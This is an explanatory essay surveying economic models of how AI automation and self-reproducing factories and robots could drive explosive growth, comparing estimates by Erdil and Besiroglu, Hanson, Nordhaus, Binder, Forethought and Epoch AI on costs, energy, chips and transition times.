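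If α, the share of income that ordinary capital earns, is a third, a machine worker is worth building when it costs less than twice the capital per human worker. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives figures of about $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers for the United States, which is about $420,000 of capital per worker. Firms would therefore pay up to about $850,000 for a machine that could fully replace an average worker.

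Machines at that price would replace workers but barely speed up growth. B would be only about 0.11, the ordinary return on capital before wear. If half of output were saved, the economy would grow 0.6 percent a year. The price of a machine worker would have to fall to about $160,000 for B to reach one third, and to about $27,000 for the economy to grow 50 percent a year at the same saving rate.

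Automation can also become profitable without cheaper robots. Trammell and Korinek point out that ordinary technological progress raises wages, which eventually makes even expensive machine workers worth building. Slow progress could therefore lead to full automation, but the growth that followed might be modest at first.

### The digital-workforce argument

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI workers could become cheap enough to cause explosive growth without any speed-up in research. In their model, the economy divides investment between AI workers and ordinary capital, and technology stands still. Output grows by more than 30 percent a year if:

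cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

They estimate the cost of replacing a worker from the computing power needed to match a human brain, which performs perhaps 10^15 operations per second. They put that cost at about $15,000 at 2023 prices. An economy that saved 20 percent of its output could then grow by more than 30 percent a year. In the AK formula, B would be about 1.5, so capital would be worth only eight months of output. If machines wore out at about 30 percent a year, growing at 30 percent would require a saving rate of 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached. They also find that delays of a few years in building up the workforce lower growth only slightly.

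The $15,000 estimate is probably too low, because it appears to be the cost of a year's computing rather than the price of the machine, which is what the model uses. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that a $30,000 chip uses $30,000 of electricity over three years, and at their utilisation rate it does the work of 1.6 brains. A machine worker would therefore cost about $19,000, or $37,500 with the electricity, and the required saving rate would be 23 to 38 percent before allowing for wear. If the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, which is also within the range of estimates, their $15,000 rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to save all its income.

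The estimate also leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial welding robot costs about $100,000. Adding one to each $15,000 AI worker would raise the required saving rate to 83 percent, though a robot that worked three shifts could replace several people. Demand would also push up chip prices. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million AI workers, a small fraction of the human workforce.

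Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge most of these problems and don't strongly endorse the calculation. They expect cheaper computing to help, since the price of computing power has been halving about every two and a half years. They see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider whether an economy can grow very fast by making more of what it already makes. If the numbers of people and machines both double, output doubles but nobody is richer. If AI workers multiply while the number of people stays fixed, each person has to consume far more, and without new inventions there may be little more worth buying. They reply that most people live far below the standard of the richest residents of their own country, so raising everyone to that standard would multiply output many times with existing products.

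The Foundation for American Innovation replies that additional AI workers would be worth less and less, like guest workers in Qatar, whose wages stay low because more migrants are always available. But total output can keep rising even if wages stay low. If equipment and housing grow with the workforce, each additional worker can produce as much as the last. The foundation also notes that migrants to the United States quickly close more than 40 percent of their pay gap with native workers, which suggests that technology and institutions make countries rich. That is good evidence about what determines B, but a country with good technology and institutions could still grow quickly by adding machine workers.

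### Hanson's 18-month doubling

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) reaches faster growth by assuming that machine workers keep getting cheaper. General technology improves by only 1 percent a year, but the price of computers halves every two years, which is a continuous decline of 35 percent a year. Once machines can do all human work, the growth rate settles at:

(technology growth + m × rate of computer price decline) ÷ (1 − k − m)

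The exponents k and m measure how strongly output responds to ordinary capital and to computers. Hanson sets k at 0.5. When computers replace workers, labour's exponent of 0.25 is added to the computers' original 0.02, so m becomes 0.27. The growth rate is then (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / 0.23, or 0.45 per year. At that rate, the economy grows 57 percent a year and doubles in about 18 months. Before automation, it doubles every 16 years.

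Growth is slower if people will pay for some services only when a human provides them. If these human-only jobs have an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

Hanson calls his assumptions conservative. Doubling every input in his model less than doubles output, which is conservative because growth would fade without better technology or cheaper computers. But he also ignores depreciation and assumes firms can build new capital instantly, and both of these assumptions raise growth.

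The result depends heavily on how fast computer prices fall. If they fell by only 1 percent a year, Hanson's formula would give growth of about 5.5 percent. Human researchers achieved the rapid price declines of the past, but sustaining them took a fast-growing research effort. Hanson's 18-month doubling could therefore happen while research was still human-limited, provided that chips made up most of the cost of a machine worker, since a robot's motors, joints and batteries are unlikely to halve in price every two years.

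Hanson also tries a version in which technology improves through production experience instead of research. There, lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth can no longer be steady and keeps accelerating. Learning from production could get around a shortage of researchers, but results this sensitive to one exponent are a poor guide to how fast the economy would grow.

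### What if machines are only fairly good substitutes?

Capital alone can sustain growth only if machines replace workers easily enough, which economists usually take to mean an elasticity of substitution above one. An elasticity above one is necessary but may not be sufficient. Suppose the elasticity is 2 and the economy starts with capital worth three years of output and earning a third of income. As machines multiply, annual output per unit of capital falls from 0.33 towards 0.037. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year, growth would eventually stop even if people saved everything.

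Better machines can overcome this, but it may take a long time. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017; journal version 2021) simulates an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and machines that improve by 10 percent a year. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then shoots up after about 70 years. The long wait makes sense because, with the same elasticity and capital earning a third of income, machines have to become 243 times better before they can multiply without output per unit of capital falling below its starting level. That takes 58 years at 10 percent a year, but about 550 years at 1 percent.

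Nordhaus then checked whether the US economy showed signs of approaching such an acceleration, which he defined as growth above 20 percent a year. His data mostly end between 2012 and 2015.

| What the model predicts | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Close to one, with no clear sign of which side it is on | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
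| Rising share of income for capital | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio of capital to output fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
| Information technology a rising share of capital | Rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive, but more than a century away |
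| Hidden gains from computers raising productivity in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

Nordhaus estimated the two dates by extending past trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital receives about 80 percent of income, and at the recent pace the US would reach that share around 2100. He also found that between 1929 and 2012, consumers shifted their spending slightly away from goods whose prices were falling fastest, which lowered growth in total consumption by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year.

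In his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson counts four of the six predictions as rejected, though the 2017 version of the paper calls one of those four ambiguous. The tests are good evidence that computers had not started an acceleration by the mid-2010s, but weak evidence about machines that can do whole jobs, because such machines could raise the elasticity. Nordhaus makes a similar point with aircraft, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the need for pilots.

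Capital could grow quickly even if machines replaced people in only some industries. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build more machines without human help, but consumer goods still require human labor. If capital earned a third of income in consumer industries and the stock of machines grew by 50 percent a year, consumption would grow by about 14 percent a year.

### Would automating research matter more?

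Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that ordinary work matters more to growth than research does, so automating ordinary jobs would add more to output than automating research alone. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. Private research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that and public research perhaps another 0.2, while additional capital per worker accounted for about half. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Epoch AI expects a larger economy to improve its technology through practice and better management, without relying mainly on formal research.

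These figures probably understate the importance of research, because part of the growth credited to capital depends on better technology. Nelson and Pack raised a similar objection to growth accounting. Epoch AI also acknowledges that if research drives all TFP growth, existing estimates imply that output is about as responsive to research spending as to capital, but only half as responsive as it is to labour.

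Epoch AI also predicts that machines will take over much ordinary work before they can fully replace researchers. It lists 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judges that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six, while the others include preparing tissue samples and operating laboratory equipment. But AI research needs little of this physical work and its staff are expensive, so companies have strong reasons to automate it early. Faster AI research could then speed up the automation of everything else, even if research directly contributed little to output.

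If production is automated before research, the objection to Epoch AI's accounting is much weaker. Adding capital could stay profitable without better technology, because machines would also supply the labor needed to use it.

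## How fast could factories and robots reproduce with today's technology?

The AK formula treats a house and a lathe as the same kind of capital, but only the lathe can help make more machines. If the owners of an automated economy wanted it to grow quickly, they could build lathes, steelworks and robots before houses. Its growth rate would then depend on what each industry needs from the others.

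### The von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if its production methods stay the same and it reinvests everything. Take an economy that makes only steel and machines, and count robots as machines:

- In a steelworks, each machine makes 20 tonnes of steel a year.
- In a machine shop, each machine makes two new machines a year.
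- Each new machine contains 10 tonnes of steel.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose the economy has 1,000 machines and puts half in steelworks and half in machine shops. The steelworks make 10,000 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the 1,000 machines the machine shops can build. Of these, 100 replace machines that wear out, so the stock grows by 900 a year, a continuous rate of 0.9, and doubles about every nine months.

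Any other split gives slower growth. For example, with 750 machines in the steelworks, the remaining 250 can build only 500 new machines a year. Two-thirds of the steel goes to waste, and the growth rate falls to 0.4.

We can get the same answer from the time a machine takes to replace itself. Building a machine takes half a year of a machine's work in the machine shop and another half-year in the steelworks, so a machine replaces itself in one year. The growth rate is 1 divided by that time, minus the share of machines that wears out each year.

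With hundreds of industries, the calculation needs one equation for each product:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital stock

Economists solve all the equations together for g, the growth rate at which every industry grows in step. Industries that don't help to make capital goods, such as hairdressing, drop out of the solution.

### Binder's calculation for the United States

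Binder applied this method in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts whose first part he revised in May 2026. He took data on purchases between industries from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which show, for example, how much steel, in dollars, goes into each dollar's worth of cars. His version covers 398 industries.

Other official statistics record how much equipment and how many structures industries own, and how fast they wear out. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, and structures lose 2 to 4 percent. Binder added about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants, bringing the total to $34 trillion.

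These capital statistics divide the economy into only about 70 industries, so each of the 398 detailed industries gets the same capital per dollar of output as the broader group it belongs to. Growth depends mainly on capital, so the result is less precise than the number of industries suggests.

The table shows how the growth rate falls as the calculation becomes more realistic. It assumes that plants run day and night, as in a wartime emergency, with pauses for maintenance.

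| What the calculation includes | Continuous rate per year | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 134% | 10 months |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 120% | 11 months |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 101% | 12 months |
| Plus construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 80% | 14 months |
| Plus consumption | 0.32 | 38% | 26 months |

Growth depends heavily on how many hours plants run. If plants kept today's hours, growth would be 57 percent a year before consumption and 26 percent after it. If every plant ran all 168 hours of the week, the figures would be 159 and 77 percent. Binder expects robots to keep plants running for somewhere between the hours of emergency operation and this maximum, since they could repair machines and change tools faster than people.

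### How much would robots and computing cost?

The calculation assumes that a humanoid robot's body costs $30,000. Humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but manufacturers make few of them and do a lot of custom engineering. A robot that works nearly all 8,760 hours of the year can replace about four full-time workers. At $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks.

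For computing, Binder uses a server with eight AI chips, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the data centre. If matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations per second, one server can replace about 130 workers, at a cost of about $3,300 per worker. Figures from Erdil and Besiroglu imply a much higher cost, about $19,000 per worker, mainly because Binder assumes a server works more than four times as many hours as a person. He also assumes the chips run close to their maximum rated speed, which real programs rarely reach.

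Because robots and AI servers are cheap compared with wages, including them lowers the growth rate only from 0.85 to 0.79. If both cost ten times as much, the rate would be 0.46, or 58 percent a year. A tenfold increase allows for a $300,000 robot, but it doesn't cover the full uncertainty about computing, because plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of 10,000. If AI needed 100 times the central estimate, each worker's share of a server would cost about $330,000, and growth would be much slower.

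### Why would machines multiply faster than the whole economy?

In the earlier AK example, an economy that reinvested everything grew by 28 percent a year. Binder's free-labour case gives 84 percent, even at today's working hours, because it leaves out most of the capital that takes longest to produce its own value. For example, a $300,000 house that would rent for $20,000 a year takes 15 years to do so. Machinery and metal industries need far less capital for each dollar of output, so an economy aiming for growth expands them.

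| Industry | Share of output now | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | close to 0 | 1.4% |
| Data centres | not counted separately | 0.5% |

These shares are only a rough guide because they use today's prices, which would change a great deal. Power plants also need a lot of capital, but every factory needs electricity, so the mix has to include them even though they slow its growth. Today's economy would take several years to shift towards this composition.

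Results are similar for other industrial countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries at today's working hours, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, where data problems inflate the result, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, or annual growth of 48 to 97 percent.

The coarser tables give the United States a rate of 0.54 instead of 0.61. Binder attributes the gap to the broad categories, which average industries that need little capital with others that need a lot. The two calculations also use different capital data, which may explain some of the gap. Broad categories can also make growth look too fast. They treat products in the same category as interchangeable, dollar for dollar, so a shortage of one specialised machine would not show up.

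### Would metals or energy run out?

Metals are a minor problem for the first several doublings. Copper is the most worrying common metal. The ore that miners dug in 1900 was about 2 percent copper, and today's is about 0.5 percent. An economy five times as large would need roughly twice as much mining equipment for each extra tonne of copper. Manufacturers could often use aluminium instead, which is abundant. Binder estimates that poorer ores of all kinds would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 per year.

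Oil is much scarcer. Building a second copy of the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the roughly 1,500 billion barrels that producers could still recover. An economy five times as large as today's would need more oil than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its current size, and coal would last longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

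To allow for all this, the calculation doubles the capital that mining and drilling need, which lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.70. Binder says this step also covers a switch to renewable energy, but his estimates for a fully electric economy are much lower. At projected 2030 costs, the rate is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar power plus four hours of battery storage. Four hours of storage would not power a solar grid through the night, so even 0.45 is probably too high.

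If construction delays slowed the solar economy in the same way as the fossil-fuelled one, its rate would fall to about 0.40, which means growth of 49 percent a year and a doubling time of about 21 months. The 80 percent in the table therefore applies to an economy that still burns mostly fossil fuels.

### Construction time and consumption

A factory produces nothing until it opens. At a continuous growth rate of 0.59 per year, output grows 34 percent in six months. Steel that sits in an unfinished building for those six months could have contributed to that growth if used elsewhere, so the delay effectively raises the building's cost by about a third.

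The calculation assumes an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Because materials arrive throughout construction, the average wait is about half the building time, so a six-month wait corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Most factories take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. With a two-year wait for structures and six months for equipment, delays alone would lower the rate from 0.79 to 0.46.

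People would also consume some of the output. Binder uses the same model of saving as in the AK example, and his results match a discount rate of 10 percent a year and an η (the preference for steady consumption) of 1.5:

(0.59 − 0.10) ÷ 1.5 = 0.33

Rounding explains the small difference from his 0.32. A discount rate of 10 percent is high for ordinary times, but Binder suggests that people might be less willing to wait if rapid automation brought a real risk of catastrophe. With a discount rate of 2 percent, growth would be 46 percent a year instead of 38 percent. With the same allowance for consumption as in Binder's table, the solar economy would grow about 22 percent a year and double in three and a half years.

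In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that output would double every 20 months if people reinvested half of it. This growth rate is close to half the rate before mining costs and delays, whereas half of 0.59 per year gives a doubling time of 28 months. He expects owners to reinvest more than half, because companies and countries that consumed too much would fall behind their rivals. If two equally large economies could each grow at 0.8 per year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would be about twice as large after two years.

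A comment posted with Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, fairly objects that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence that it is likely. Competition is a reason to expect high investment, but governments could restrict automation, and no machines can yet run a whole supply chain.

Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short, because workers could move to the remaining tasks. With a doubling time of 14 months, that would take about five years. But labour would run short much sooner if the remaining tasks were ones that few people can learn, such as maintaining the equipment in a chip factory.

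### Could chip factories keep up?

Every essential input has to grow as fast as the rest of the economy. For example, if chip output could grow by only 30 percent a year and every robot needed the same amount of computing, the number of working robots could not grow faster than 30 percent a year for long, even if steel were plentiful.

Chips don't look like a bottleneck in the input-output tables. Data centres account for half a percent of output in the fastest-growing economy, so that economy could spend several times as much on chips without slowing down much. Longer building times for chip factories need not be a bottleneck either, because an economy can start building more of them earlier. Robots could also use older kinds of chip that are easier to make, though these would use more electricity.

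However, input-output tables record what chips cost and don't show how hard it is to expand production. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on specialised suppliers. The tables group these machines with much simpler ones. The number of Nvidia AI chips has grown quickly in recent years, but it started from a small base, and their production could take factory capacity and skilled staff from the rest of the chip industry. That could not continue once AI chips made up most of the industry.

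In Part 4 of the series, Binder accepts that robots, vehicles and chips could hold back growth more than energy or bulk materials do, because their supply chains are longer. This is probably the largest gap in the argument that annual doubling is physically possible. A few years of slow chip growth would matter less if the economy started with a large stock of chips.

### Do other estimates agree?

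Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also concludes that the number of robots could double in about a year with today's physical technology. It assumes that AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies.

One of the note's two methods compares what factories produce with what they cost. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which implies a doubling time of about two years. Running factories day and night and using AI to manage them better might reduce this to a year or less. The ratio excludes the mines and power plants that supply factories, which would also have to multiply. Binder's calculation includes them.

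The other method estimates how quickly a robot could earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive does $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it pays for itself in five months. Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years because building new robot factories at that pace would be very expensive. It then lowers the estimate to about one year to account for cheap AI labour inside the factories. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

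*The AI Industrial Explosion* also cites a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI as consistent with doubling in about a year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting comparing factories' output with their cost.

Forethought expects growth to speed up as robots get cheaper to make. It estimates that the cost of robots halves after their number doubles one to five times, and that halving the cost doubles their growth rate. That estimate is doubtful if human researchers still limit new technology. One of the figures behind it, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy, relates technology to research effort, not to the number of machines built. Most of the other figures come from industries where costs fell as production rose, but research was often growing in the same years.

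### Why older factories might reproduce faster

Firms chose the production methods of 2017 when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. In an automated economy, labour would be cheap, but money invested in one machine could have doubled elsewhere within a year or so. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* chooses methods to suit these new conditions, using only techniques that industry has already used or could adopt without new discoveries. It finds doubling times of four to eight months.

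Two hypothetical steel mills that produce the same amount of steel show why the choice changes. A worker costs $70,000 a year today, and a machine could later do the same work for 8 percent of that, which is about Binder's estimate. Interest and wear on equipment cost 10 percent of its price each year today and 70 percent in the fast-growing economy.

| | Older mill | Modern mill |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $1 million | $3 million |
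| Workers, human or robotic | 50 | 5 |
| Yearly cost today | $3.6 million | $0.65 million |
| Yearly cost after automation | $0.98 million | $2.1 million |

The modern mill is much cheaper today, but the older one is cheaper after automation and takes a third as much equipment to copy. American manufacturing mostly made the same change after 1947, replacing workers with more and better machines. Output per worker rose, but so did the capital needed for each unit of output. As a result, the free-labour von Neumann rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947.

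Companies could reoptimise production by dropping offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs, which they would no longer need, and by using AI to bring average plants closer to the best ones. Equipment could also be lighter and less durable, because a long life adds little value when the economy doubles every year. Such an economy grows about a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine that lasts that long is a negligible part of it for nearly all of the machine's life.

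| Production methods | Continuous rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods without facilities for people | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| The same, with better management, lighter equipment and more robots per machine | 1.28 | 6.5 months |
| Cheapest methods from 1947 to 2017 for the products easiest to compare, without facilities for people | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Cheapest methods for all 97 comparable products, with better management and lighter equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 4.9 months |

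All of these figures assume that AI cuts construction times to the fastest on record and that regulation causes no delay. They also leave out consumption and costlier mining. Allowing for consumption as before would lower the growth rate of 1.12 to about 0.68, or 97 percent growth a year.

Removing offices is the most reliable change, since an unstaffed factory doesn't need them. The others are much less certain. Evidence on how easily firms replace machines with workers comes from small differences in wages, not a 92 percent fall in the cost of labour. Claude, an AI model, estimated without test data how much lighter each type of equipment could be. No one has combined 1947 methods with robots in a working supply chain.

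Even so, the historical decline matters for an economy where humans still limit research. Engineers worked for decades on saving labour, so they may have left many ways of saving capital unexplored. Some of the gains from saving capital would come from adapting known designs, which should be easier than making discoveries. But if AI could not do that engineering either, human engineers would have to redesign hundreds of industries, and the gains would arrive slowly.

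### What would slow research cost in energy?

Energy is the clearest case where better technology could speed up reproduction. In Part 4, Binder calculates how long each industry takes to produce enough of its own output to build itself again, including what its suppliers use. Steelmaking takes about 18 days and machine tools about 29. Generating power with today's solar panels takes 1.6 years.

That long payback time slows the whole economy. With 2017 methods and no facilities for people, the growth rate is 1.15 per year on current energy sources but only 0.48 (62 percent a year) on solar. Part 1 gives 0.61 for solar without batteries at 2023 costs, even though it includes offices and other facilities that Part 4 removes. So the estimates for a solar economy are uncertain even when the technology is known.

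Binder then designs a solar power system to reproduce as fast as possible. Most of the weight of today's panels is there to help them last about 25 years outdoors. His panel is a plastic film that lasts one year and weighs about 100 grams per square metre. It uses two thin layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light well. Robots roll out the film and staple it to the ground. Iron-air batteries store electricity for the night by turning iron ore into metal and letting it rust again.

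With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, this system takes about 10 days to generate the energy needed to build it. Building the factories that make it raises the minimum doubling time to 13 days, and processing and construction delays raise it to 16. Across four versions of the design, with and without storage or long power lines, the minimum ranges from 9 to 23 days.

The design assumes decades of engineering progress. No company makes this kind of panel on a large scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, although it would have to last a year. The system would also exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, compared with the 18 terawatts the world uses now. At one doubling every 16 days, it would grow from 18 to 100 terawatts in about six weeks. Producers could extract more iodine from seawater, but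 they would probably need a panel that doesn't use caesium.

If people still did the research, most of these improvements might take many years, partly because durability tests take time. But better energy technology alone would not let the whole economy double in weeks. Even with free energy, the economy in Binder's model grows at about 1.5 per year, doubling in about five and a half months, because machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit growth. If energy technology got no better than today's solar power, doubling would take about 17 months.

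## How long would the first doublings take, starting from today's economy?

The growth rates in Binder's calculation apply to an economy that already produces mostly machines, metals and buildings, while today's economy produces mostly for consumers. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of US output, compared with 17 percent in the fastest-growing mix. Even if robots replaced every worker overnight, the US would have too few machine shops and steelworks to grow near its maximum rate.

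Suppose the earlier example economy, with its steelworks and machine shops, also has bakeries. Of its 1,000 machines, 850 bake bread and 150 make steel and machines. Those 150 can build 150 new machines a year, but 100 old ones wear out, so the stock initially grows at 5 percent a year. If people keep eating the same amount of bread, every extra machine can be used to make more machines. The stock then grows by 8 percent in the first year and by 18, 38, 68 and 100 percent in the next four. The first doubling takes a little over three years and the second takes 14 months.

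### Binder's model of the transition

In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out the same transition for the United States. He begins with a simple version in which investors put a share s of GDP each year into a separate group of automated factories. These factories reinvest everything they make and grow at the von Neumann rate g. If capital is worth κ years of output, the new factories produce as much as the whole old economy after this many years:

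time to first doubling = ln(1 + g × κ / s) / g

With g at 0.6 per year, κ at 3 and s at 13 percent, the first doubling takes about four and a half years. Cutting s to 0.1 percent delays it only to twelve and a half years, because most of the growth comes from the factories themselves. Americans now spend 13 percent of GDP on buildings, equipment and housing, but much of that replaces things that have worn out. If only 5 percent were free for the new factories, the first doubling would take about six years.

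Binder's full model covers 71 industries, each of which can produce only as much as its existing machines and buildings allow. A planner decides how much each industry makes and which ones to expand. Consumption and foreign trade stay as they are today, and all additional output becomes new capital.

The planner's final goal hardly affects the result. Whether the goal is more shoes or more electricity in ten years, the best plan is to expand the industries that reproduce fastest, then switch to making the desired product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because drivers on a long trip save time by taking the motorway even if it isn't the most direct route.

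Industries grow at such different rates that no single date marks the doubling of the economy. Machinery and basic metals double within months because they start small. Binder measures doublings by the output of utilities, mainly electricity and gas, because everything needs energy and utilities are the slowest to expand of the industries that matter for growth. They expand slowly because they are already large, which leaves less spare output to redirect, and because power plants need a lot of capital.

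| Energy output compared with today | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

By the third doubling, the economy is growing at close to its maximum rate. In this version of the model, output at that rate doubles every 1.3 years if plants keep today's operating hours, and every year if they run day and night.

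Using energy to measure growth probably overstates how long the economy takes to double. When plants run day and night, investment passes 60 percent of output by the second year while consumption stays fixed. If consumption starts at about four-fifths of output and falls below 40 percent, total output must have doubled by then, a few months before energy does.

Binder finds that converting existing buildings and machines to new uses would save a few months at most, because most of what the economy could spare is housing and other property that can't make steel or machines.

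### Delays and saving

The times in the table assume that new plants start producing immediately and that people go without any increase in consumption. Relaxing both assumptions slows the transition considerably. The next table shows how many years energy output takes to double and quadruple when plants run day and night.

| Most that people invest | No construction delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
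|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 and 3.8 | 4.1 and 6.0 | 5.6 and 7.8 |
| 50% of output | 2.6 and 4.5 | 4.3 and 6.6 | 5.8 and 8.4 |
| 30% of output | 3.8 and 6.6 | 5.3 and 8.5 | 6.7 and over 10 |

Saving more than about 70 percent of output brings no further gain, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand any faster. Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years.

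With a half-year delay and a 50 percent saving rate, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, which is average growth of about 17 percent a year. The second takes 2.3 years, or growth of 35 percent a year, and by then the economy has nearly reached the fastest pace that this saving rate allows. Growth of 50 percent a year would require people to save more or technology to improve.

The calculation starts on the day machines can do every job, and assumes that investors and builders are ready to act. Firms might hesitate to build steelworks for customers that don't exist yet, and the first automated building sites would probably be slow. Energy would also take longer to double if solar plants, which need more capital, replaced fossil fuels. On the other hand, the economy would probably have started producing more robots, chips and power before full automation arrived. China would start closer to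 the fastest-growing mix than the United States, since it makes more than half of the world's steel.

In Binder's figures, the number of robots grows from almost nothing to over 20 million around the fourth year. Epoch AI's 2025 study of humanoid supply chains found that production could plausibly reach 5 to 15 million a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply, so Binder's early figures are ambitious but not absurd.

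### What could AI do with human hands?

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to learn office work before robots learn physical work. In the meantime, AI could direct people. For example, it could plan a construction job hour by hour and tell each worker through a headset what to do next. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold without any robots:

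| Source of the increase | Multiplies output by |
|---|---|
| Workers become more productive | 2 |
| Companies become better run | 3 |
| More people do manual work | 2 |

These factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10.

The doubling of workers' productivity looks high. Davidson and Hadshar cite studies of mostly manual jobs in which workers three standard deviations above average, about one in 740, produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. A headset can give workers knowledge but not strength or manual skill, and on many production lines the machines set the pace.

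The estimate of a threefold gain from better management is based on productivity differences between firms. A firm two standard deviations above average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as an average one, but part of that advantage comes from better equipment, which instructions can't provide. Well-run firms also tend to have productive workers, so the first two factors overlap. In an experiment that the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in 2013, free consulting raised productivity at large Indian textile firms by 17 percent in the first year. AI managers might do much better than consultants, but a threefold gain would be far larger.

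Doubling the number of manual workers is realistic in rich countries, where many office workers could switch to manual work. It is less realistic for the world as a whole, because most workers in poorer countries already do physical work. The new workers would also need equipment. If capital earns a third of income and its quantity stays fixed, doubling the workforce raises output by only 59 percent. Night shifts would raise that figure by using the same machines for longer.

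More cautious factors of 1.3, 1.5 and 1.6 would multiply physical output by about three. Physical industries produce roughly a third of world output, so if this took six years and nothing else grew, the world economy would grow by about 9 percent a year. A tenfold rise in physical output over the same period would mean 26 percent a year, but factories would run short of power well before output rose that much. American power stations generate less than half of what they would if they ran at full output all year, and solar and wind farms can't do that.

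This gain would come only once, but it could come before any robot factory exists. It also needs no new physical technology, so a shortage of human researchers would hardly affect it.

### Investment before full automation

Binder's model leaves out the years in which AI can do some jobs but not others. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates those years. Investment buys chips and pays for research on hardware and software, which together determine how much computing AI can use. With more computing, AI can do more kinds of work and there can be more "digital workers". Both raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing. The simulation includes the cost of expanding chip production and data centres quickly.

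It also comes fairly close to human-limited research in one respect, because it holds all technology fixed except AI hardware and software, as the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), explains. Steelworks and power plants therefore never improve. But more spending speeds up AI research, so a fixed group of human researchers does not limit that research.

In the simulation, investment in computing can exceed 10 percent of world GDP before AI earns much. That is about 50 times the level when Epoch AI released the model. People invest early because the eventual reward is so large, given that workers worldwide now earn about $50 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the best investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion. When they allowed for uncertain returns and for developers capturing only part of the benefit, initial investment fell from 24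 to about 15 percent of world output. That was still far above actual spending, and they can't fully explain the gap.

Even under cautious assumptions about research, the world has enough computing power within two decades to automate most tasks. Growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, but it exceeds 30 percent a year only once AI can do 50 to 70 percent of them. When Potlogea and Ho also assumed that displaced workers never move to other tasks, growth was 12 percent a year with 40 percent of tasks automated, and it became explosive only around full automation.

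Automating 30 percent of tasks allows a few years of rapid growth, even though the remaining tasks limit the gain. The simulation has an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.61, so by the earlier formula for research capacity, this automation can raise the effective amount of labour by at most 2.5 times. Growth then fades unless AI keeps taking over more tasks.

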